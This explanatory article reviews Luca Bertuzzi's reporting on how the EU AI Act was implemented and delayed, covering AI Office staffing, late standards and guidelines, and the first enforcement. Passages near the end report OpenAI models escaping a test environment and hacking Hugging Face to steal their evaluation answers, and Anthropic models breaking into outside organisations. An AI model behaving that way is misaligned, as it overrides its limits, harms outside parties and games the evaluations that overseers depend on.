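# Luca Bertuzzi's reporting on how the EU AI Act was put into effect and delayed, 2024 to 2026

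## Who is Luca Bertuzzi, and what was he reporting on?

Luca Bertuzzi is a journalist in Brussels who has followed the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, since the EU institutions were negotiating it. The law, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations were due to take effect in stages over the following three years. From June 2024 until the spring of 2026, Bertuzzi worked for MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, where he covered how the EU began applying the law and then moved to postpone its heaviest rules. Many of his stories drew on documents that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not published.

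### From Euractiv to Euronews

Bertuzzi studied at the University of Bologna and the London School of Economics, and has worked as a freelance reporter and a consultant. He became an editor at Euractiv, an EU policy news site, in April 2021, according to an MLex staff note published in June 2024 by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. As technology editor, he ran a team of four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to his MLex staff biography, *Luca Bertuzzi*.

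The AI Act took shape in those years. The European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the Commission settle the final wording of EU laws in private talks, and they reached a political deal on this one on 8 December 2023. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduced Bertuzzi as "a window into the process" in *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act's political deal and what's next*. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, wrote that many people regarded him as the leading source on the negotiations. Both were introducing him as a guest, so their praise is partly courtesy.

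Bertuzzi's best-known act of that period was posting the full negotiated text of the AI Act on 22 January 2024. The 892-page document set out the three institutions' positions and the draft compromise in four columns. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* quotes him giving "the massive public attention" as his reason and calling the decision "rather unprecedented". National delegates had received the text only the afternoon before. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, posted a 258-page version shortly afterwards.

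Bertuzzi won an AI Policy Leader Award in 2024. MLex's staff note credits the award to his work on the AI Act but doesn't name the body that gave it. MLex hired him that June as senior AI correspondent. On 31 March 2026, Roush (2026), in *MLex’s Bertuzzi departing for Euronews*, reported that Bertuzzi, by then MLex's chief AI correspondent, was leaving to become chief political correspondent at the broadcaster Euronews.

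Bertuzzi kept covering the Act under his new title. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) explained the rules to a general audience on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained the power to enforce them. His byline is also on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. It covers an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and the unsettled question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes its testing environment.

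### What the AI Act regulates

The law began as a set of rules about uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide, divides AI systems into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The law bans these uses outright. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.
- High risk. These systems may go on sale, but they carry the Act's heaviest duties. Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan belongs here.
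- Limited risk. The main duty is openness, such as labelling AI-generated content.
- Minimal or no risk. The Act leaves these systems largely alone.

A system can count as high-risk either because it serves a purpose in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or policing, or because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. Lawmakers gave the two groups different deadlines, and much of the later argument about delay concerned those deadlines.

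ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because a chatbot has no single purpose, and a law based on purposes would barely cover the model behind it. After ChatGPT's launch in 2022, as Bertuzzi recounts, EU policymakers decided to cover the models too. France, Germany and Italy resisted late in the negotiations, and parliamentary officials at one point walked out over it. The final law sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers must document how they built the model, disclose information about the copyrighted material they used in training, and tell companies that build on the model what it can do.

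Providers of the most capable models have further duties because lawmakers judged that such models could cause large-scale harm. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, evaluate it, and assess and reduce its risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

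Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the firm is responsible for the high-risk system.

They also answer to different authorities. Marcelin (2026) calls the arrangement a hybrid in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. National authorities police AI systems. In each country, a notifying authority appoints the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before they reach the market, and a market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can demand documents and impose fines. Only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Bertuzzi reported repeatedly on the office's staffing. The European AI Board, with one representative per country,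 advises and coordinates.

Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned use and 3% for most other breaches, according to EU Reporter, a Brussels news site. Researchers whom Marcelin cites expect enforcement by national authorities to be uneven. Early signs support them. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27.

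### A law that needed other documents

Much of the Act consists of general requirements. The text that Bertuzzi leaked, for instance, required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and that these overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer cannot build to these requirements without knowing how much training is enough and what controls the overseer must have. Three kinds of document were meant to provide such details.

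Guidelines explain how the European Commission interprets the law. They are not binding, but a company that ignores them takes a risk because the Commission also helps enforce the law. In late 2025 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, what the high-risk requirements mean in practice, and who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system.

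The harmonised standards are technical specifications that the Commission requested from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. A company may also prove compliance in another way, but that is more complicated and costs more, as the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith points out. When the standards were late, companies therefore still had to comply but lacked the easiest way to do so.

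The code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and it came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and most leading Western AI companies signed, with the notable exception of Meta.

Lawmakers set the calendar on the assumption that all this material would be ready in time. The bans came first, along with a duty on organisations to make sure their staff understand the AI they use ("AI literacy"), according to ITPro's *A big enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act just passed*. For models, enforcement was set to start a year after the duties themselves, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. Most other rules were to follow in August 2026, and TechInformed, a technology news site, gives August 2027 for high-risk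 AI embedded in other products.

| Original date | What was due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed areas; the Commission's power to enforce the model rules |
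| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The first two dates did not change. The AI omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### MLex and the market for early drafts

When a law depends on unfinished documents, people want news of them, and MLex sells that kind of news. According to MLex's own history, two Brussels reporters, Robert McLeod and Duncan Lumsden, founded the company in 2005 for competition lawyers, and the legal publisher LexisNexis bought it in 2015.

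McLeod had quarrelled with a Bloomberg editor who wanted to cut a confidential procedural detail from a story. The detail mattered only to people involved in the process, but McLeod thought they would pay for it. In *McLeod on how MLex sets itself apart*, an interview with Roush (2016), he said law firms made up about 60% of subscribers, companies 20% and governments more than 10%. Those figures are old, but the readership still seems similar. LexisNexis' *Why MLex?*, a sales page, claims that 94% of the world's top 50 law firms use MLex and promises them news "before anyone else".

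An early draft would help such readers plan and lobby. A company facing an August 2026 deadline has to budget, hire and redesign products well before then, and a draft guideline is the best available clue to what the regulator will expect. Because a draft can still change, a law firm that sees one in time can tell its clients what to lobby for.

Bertuzzi wrote heavily about compliance costs and deadlines, as might be expected given that readership. He also covered other concerns. For example, he reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the EU Ombudsman that the code of practice let AI companies avoid disclosing how much energy they use in training.

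McLeod described the price only as "not cheap". Without a subscription, readers of most MLex articles see the headline, byline, date, a summary paragraph and perhaps the opening sentence. Some work is available without a subscription. LexisNexis offers a download of Bertuzzi's 24-page guide to the EU's AI rules, written for the *MLex Insight Series*, and people MLex interviews sometimes republish the article.

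### What each kind of story can establish

Bertuzzi is most associated with stories based on leaked drafts. *Planned EU AI Act changes to include centralized enforcement, regulatory tweaks* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published on 6 November 2025, used "an early draft, obtained by MLex" to describe amendments that the Commission was to present on 19 November. The draft gave the AI Office more power, delayed some labelling duties and eased the burden on mid-sized companies. A story like this is good evidence that a draft with those contents existed that day, and anyone could check it against the official proposal thirteen days later. It cannot show what the Commission will finally propose, let alone what Parliament and the governments will accept.

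In February 2025, *EU AI Act's interplay with medical device rules outlined in draft* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on an early draft of guidance. This draft carried less weight than some others because its text could still change and authorities could then choose how to apply it.

Internal papers and governments' position papers are firmer evidence, but only for a narrow range of claims. In November 2025, Bertuzzi used internal documents to report that the European AI Board was preparing to reform itself and might elect its first chair in December. Such papers can show what was on the agenda but not how the vote would go, and Bertuzzi allowed for that by writing "if all goes to plan".

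Readers have to take the most on trust when a story relies on unnamed people. Bertuzzi's stories of this kind usually say "MLex has learned", without making clear who spoke, how many sources there were or what they hoped to gain by talking. On 26 May 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application*, reported that the Commission was thinking of postponing the law, but that the plan was "still to be confirmed". In July Bertuzzi (2025), in *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board*, gave 18 September as a possible date for a decision. By 3 September Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, reported that the meeting had been moved to 24 October. Reports of intentions ordinarily carry the risk that plans will change. The July story was not false, since it claimed only that a decision could come on 18 September,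 but a company that had planned around that date would have been wrong.

Named officials are the easiest sources to check. McLeod told Roush in 2016 that MLex quoted no one, but by 2025 its AI coverage quoted officials by name. In *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2025) quoted the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 6 June, the day she spoke. Her remark shows that she was willing to keep a delay open in public, but not whether she wanted one. Interviews also show what officials will say publicly without establishing what they privately think. In *Interview with MLex*, which Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) republished in full, the authority's head announced that it would become a market surveillance authority under the Act. An official describing the future of his own office is well placed to know, but has good reason to present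 it as well prepared.

### Reporting and opinion

His opinions appear mainly in short social media posts. In October and November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) mostly posted links on Bluesky with two-sentence summaries, sometimes under a label such as "SCOOP" or "LEAK". He occasionally added a judgement. For example, he reported that international standards bodies had declined to develop two AI standards in parallel with their European counterparts, and called this "a major setback for global alignment and efficiency".

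Reporting and interpretation are harder to separate in a post of 24 October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority had found that ChatGPT, Grok and Le Chat gave biased voting advice, and Bertuzzi wrote that their makers "may have just received their first EU AI Act warning shot". The link to the AI Act was his interpretation, though a hedged one, and not part of the regulator's finding. The Dutch authority had no power to act on it because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers would not begin for more than nine months.

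At Euronews he has given a little more of his own opinion. In his August 2026 explainer, he suggests that the most advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work, and that the wait "might be worth it" if Europeans can trust the models. He gives no example of a launch that the Act had delayed.

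## What did he report about the AI Office's readiness to enforce the law?

Bertuzzi reported that the AI Office was short of senior staff and dependent on companies' goodwill. Later events mostly support him. The office filled its last leadership post only days before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Four months later, it had sent formal questions to dozens of companies but had not announced a fine.

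### Two empty posts

The Commission presented the AI Office's structure on 29 May 2024. Brandstätter and Hersey (2024) reported for MLex, in *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance*, that the office would promote AI as well as regulate it. Lucilla Sioli, who already ran the Commission's work on AI and digital industry, became director. Of the office's five units, the one for AI safety and the one for regulation and compliance had the most to do with enforcement. The other three dealt with robotics, innovation policy and socially useful AI. The Commission planned a staff of about 140.

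In June 2024, the AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser and no head for its AI safety unit, which assesses the most capable models, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission did not expect to announce either appointment before the summer.

On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit had a head after eighteen months without one. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi added that the office still lacked its scientific adviser, and that a recent departure would probably bring more changes at the top.

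Finding the adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among people already working for the EU institutions, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the credentials, and that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists. The Commission found no one suitable inside the institutions and invited outsiders to apply, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. The free openings of these two MLex stories carry no byline, so there is no basis for crediting them to Bertuzzi.

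Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser on AI closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the post was still empty in May 2025 despite "dozens of applications". The European Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, at the end of July 2026.

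By then the code of practice and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models were a year old, so the office had spent its formative period without the person meant to guide its scientific work. It did have other experts. Transformer names early recruits to the safety unit from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

### How many people are enough?

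Several things made hiring slow. Transformer found in autumn 2025 that recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the Commission was under pressure to balance nationalities. The hiring procedure took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

The office had just over 125 staff at that point and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but it fell short. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official put the total at 145 in July 2026.

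So the office reached the size planned in 2024, but the total is a poor measure of its capacity to enforce the law, because only 38 of the 145 worked in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament (MEP), had argued in December 2024 that those two units needed at least 200 people combined. The UK institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, though it had no equivalent law to enforce.

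Bertuzzi's main contribution was to show that the Commission itself wanted more staff for the AI Office. On 6 November 2025, in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), he reported a plan to hire 53 people. They would handle the extra supervision that the AI omnibus was to give the office, and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. In a post the same day, he wrote that €12 million for the sandbox would come from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund.

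The following summer, the Commission announced that it was requesting 38 people. It is unclear whether they are part of the 53. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July as if the office were already hiring them. Soares had reported a day earlier that the posts were a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget, which means the office started enforcing the rules without them.

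On 18 May 2026, five MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match the scale of its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Christoph (2026) made a similar criticism in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* and cited a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

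The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, answered a parliamentary question on the subject before the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen also pointed out that companies would have to answer the office's requests from August. This is a fair reply to doubts about the unit's expertise, but it does not address the MEPs' point about the amount of work.

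### Who should run the European AI Board?

The AI Office also faced a challenge from national governments over the European AI Board. Under the Act, a national representative chairs the board, but the AI Office provides its secretariat and prepares the agenda. That gives the Commission considerable influence over a body meant to represent the member states.

Austria wanted to reduce that influence. On 13 October 2025 Bertuzzi reported that it was pushing for a smaller role for the AI Office, an elected chair with more power, and clearer rules for the board's subgroups. The internal documents behind his November story showed that the reform would probably come in stages. Governments still had to settle the chair's duties, the length of a term and whether a chair could serve again.

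The two reports show that at least one government objected to the Commission's position and that others took the question of the chair seriously. They don't show how much of Austria's plan had support. The AI omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved enforcement power towards Brussels by widening the AI Office's supervisory role (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

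### A year of duties without penalties

In a May 2025 post, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had admitted it would not start enforcing the rules before August 2026. He called the Act's staggered timeline "more fiction than reality".

The law gave the Commission power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only from August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. A company that released a new model in September 2025 without documenting it would have broken the law, but the Commission could not yet have fined it. Companies with models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The gap was longer for the Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025. The European Commission dates the start of their enforcement to August 2026 as well.

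Bertuzzi's view that the timeline was a fiction depends on what companies did in the meantime, and the best evidence for it is one of his own later stories. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 24 March 2026) quoted an official as saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information. The larger providers were also reluctant to share the summary of training data, which the law already required. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the office had also struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

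The AI Office still received information from providers during that year and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed how they assess and reduce risks. Most of the relevant companies were also implementing the code of practice. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of providers, describes the office's approach in this period as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bertuzzi's phrase is accurate about penalties but too strong about the duties themselves, because many companies did change their practices, though the largest could choose how much to tell the regulator.

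### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the choice has no longer been theirs. Christoph describes three powers, which the Commission can use in order of severity:

- It can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and details of training data.
- If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, which can include the source code.
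- It can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. A provider can offer commitments to address a serious risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

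The European Commission said in advance that it would keep talking to companies first and use these powers where talking was "not sufficient". Critics feared it would never use them. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups published an open letter urging the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

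The question became urgent that July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Soon after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Brussels had found out about the OpenAI case "from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported.

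### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported for MLex in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and selected developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report. The security questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said some developers had received no security request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

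By September the Commission was speaking more sharply. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that providers needed to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models if necessary. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news agency AFP, also quotes him as saying that the AI Act was "fully enforced". That was an overstatement, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had so far publicly used only the mildest of its powers over models.

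Bertuzzi, by then at Euronews, reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In a speech that day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the recipients. On 9 October the Commission had convened a special meeting of its AI Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss models escaping human control.

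Euronews described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, which was true in the ordinary sense, but the EU had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

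The closest precedent, the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, suggests that this is not unusually slow. After that law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission took some months to open its first formal case, against X. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine within a year. But AI companies had already had a year to prepare, so the Commission has less reason to give them more time.

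A formal case would also test how far the law reaches. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the office would lack authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, however many staff it had.

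## Why were the guidelines and technical standards late?

The standards were late mainly because the Commission asked for technical rules with few precedents, and a very large committee had to agree on them by consensus. The Commission was writing the guidelines itself, and Bertuzzi reported that they were late because it gave priority to amending the AI Act. His reports of both delays were accurate, although one date he passed on for the guidelines was too early.

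### How a standard gains legal force

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but only the Commission can give them legal effect. For the AI Act the process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
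2. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through the standards body of their own country. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
3. Each finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If so, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
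5. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from the presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains, an authority that doubts such a company's compliance has to disprove it.

A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not yet cited in the Official Journal gives no such protection.

### From August 2025 to late 2026

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's final text, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned of "significant delays" in September 2024, and in April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. Two months later, the Commission issued a new request that still gave them only ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. They missed that deadline too, and by October 2025 they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, after the August 2026 start date then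 set for the high-risk rules.

JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees ever, according to the adamleonsmith newsletter, and it has to build agreement among all its members. The newsletter also notes that the Act calls for standards in areas that have no established practice to write down.

Existing international standards were of limited help. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. It decided against this, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company could manage its own business risks well without addressing those.

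The drafts also had basic faults. The European Commission later told the EU Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

The MLex story *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act* described a choice between covering more of the law's duties and avoiding further delay.

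### Six drafts for a small group

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025. On 22 October, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* that they had taken the "unprecedented decision" to suspend their usual consensus process and let selected experts finish the delayed work. Specialists involved in the drafting strongly opposed this, and critics thought it broke the bodies' own rules. He also reported that the boards had decided to fast-track some standards regardless of the comments received.

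In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC said that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The existing working groups would see each draft for final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. If the enquiry result was positive, there would be no formal vote. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary, and argued that they had to balance inclusiveness against timely delivery.

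The accounts differ more in tone than in substance. CEN and CENELEC did not accept that they had abandoned consensus, but they confirmed that a few people would write texts that a whole committee would normally negotiate, and that where the vote was skipped, comments from the enquiry would be dealt with only in the next version of the standard. For a company using the first version, the effect would be the same as "disregarding" the comments, though that is a harsh word for it. If a commenter spotted a serious flaw, the main remaining safeguard would be the Commission's check before citation.

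MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reported that the leaders of several of the standards had asked for the consensus process back. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) noted warnings from committee members about "serious unintended consequences". These leaders and committee members knew the drafts best, but they were also losing control of them. CEN and CENELEC reasonably answered that companies would soon have legal duties and no standards to follow.

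### The break with ISO and IEC

The change also caused trouble abroad. Long-standing agreements allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt standards from the international organisations ISO and IEC in Europe, with or without changes. When the European and international bodies develop a standard in parallel, companies can hope to follow much the same text in Europe and elsewhere.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 27 October, in *EU AI standard setters’ pause of consensus process has international fallout*, that ISO and IEC had refused to develop two standards in parallel with the Europeans, one on computer vision (software that interprets images) and the other on natural language processing. The US and others opposed European leadership of the work.

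Opinion in Europe was split, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*. Some national experts feared that years of technical work would be wasted. Others were content to pause the parallel work because they cared more about European sovereignty and consistency with EU law.

Bertuzzi's story links the refusal to the suspension of consensus, but the October decision worsened a split between JTC 21 and the international bodies that had begun earlier, at Europe's initiative. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

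### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

A separate dispute was about who was writing the standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the EU Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public had a right to know who the experts worked for, since the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September, three weeks before the boards created the drafting group.

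The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not fully answer the complaint, because independents could include consultants, and the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission had a stronger argument against applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude people from AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

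Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. She investigated the Commission's conduct, so her finding does not settle whether CEN and CENELEC broke their own rules in October 2025.

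### Was there a plan B?

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission issue its own technical requirements, called common specifications. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a standard is late because the subject is technically complex. Technical complexity was at least part of the reason these standards were late.

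In April 2025 the Commission sounded willing to step in. Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that its spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies.

By October the Commission had ruled out common specifications, the formal fallback, for the time being. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reported on 15 October that officials had told members of the European Parliament that the Commission lacked the time and staff to write them. In its reply to the Ombudswoman four months later, the Commission confirmed the decision but explained it more diplomatically, emphasising the value of standards that reflect a consensus of industry and society. It said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

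On 20 November, the day after the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, a Commission official said there was "no plan B" for complying with them other than the standards. *There's no plan B over AI Act’s standards, EU Commission official says* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the remark as an attempt to show that the drafters were still under pressure despite the proposed delay. ETUC also expected the proposal to have little effect on the committee's work (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

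The remark was too strong if taken literally. The Commission told the Ombudswoman in February that it was considering alternatives and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The Commission planned non-binding guidelines for use until the standards were ready, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which cites documents seen by the news site Euractiv.

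But such guidance would be a weak substitute. A company could learn from it what the authorities expect, but would still have to prove that it complied. The Swedish trade agency, Kommerskollegium, notes in *Common Specifications* that businesses without a harmonised standard often have to pay for costly outside assessments. The official was right in a narrower sense, since the Commission was not preparing anything that could replace the standards.

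### The guidelines

The Commission's guidelines were late too, although it could publish them without a committee's consensus. On 8 October 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* that guidelines on how the Act overlaps with other EU laws would come only from the third quarter of 2026. He took the date from an official document released that day. The other laws include the GDPR, which governs personal data, and the rules on product safety, online platforms and copyright. A company selling software to sort job applications, for example, has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR, and would have received the guidelines only weeks before the high-risk rules were due to start, or even afterwards.

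The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk had a legal deadline of 2 February 2026. On 21 January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU’s guidelines for risky AI systems to see finalization delay* that the Commission would miss it. The Commission would publish a draft for consultation within weeks and expected to adopt the final version in March or April.

Bertuzzi was right about the missed deadline, but the rest of the timetable did not hold. He had said only that adoption was "currently expected" in the spring. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published only a draft, and not until 19 May.

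Bertuzzi attributed the missed February deadline to the priority the Commission gave to its proposals for amending the Act. When the timetable slipped again, a spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to take in as much feedback as possible. Both explanations could be true, since they concern different delays.

The May draft sets out general principles, then separately covers safety parts of regulated products and the eight listed areas, such as education and policing. It gives non-exhaustive examples for each. Companies had until 23 June to comment, and Duball reported that it was unclear when a final version would follow. The AI omnibus has made the wait less damaging by moving the first high-risk deadline to December 2027. Even if the Commission published both sets of guidelines at the end of 2026, companies would have about eleven months to use them.

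### One standard so far

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the requested standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider must have, including how the provider documents and controls its work. A company can use the standard to show that it has the right procedures, but not that its product is accurate, secure or open to human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

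The quality management standard gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, Marcelin wrote that all the others were still in development. A Luxembourg government list from 2026, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, lists the drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the code of practice.

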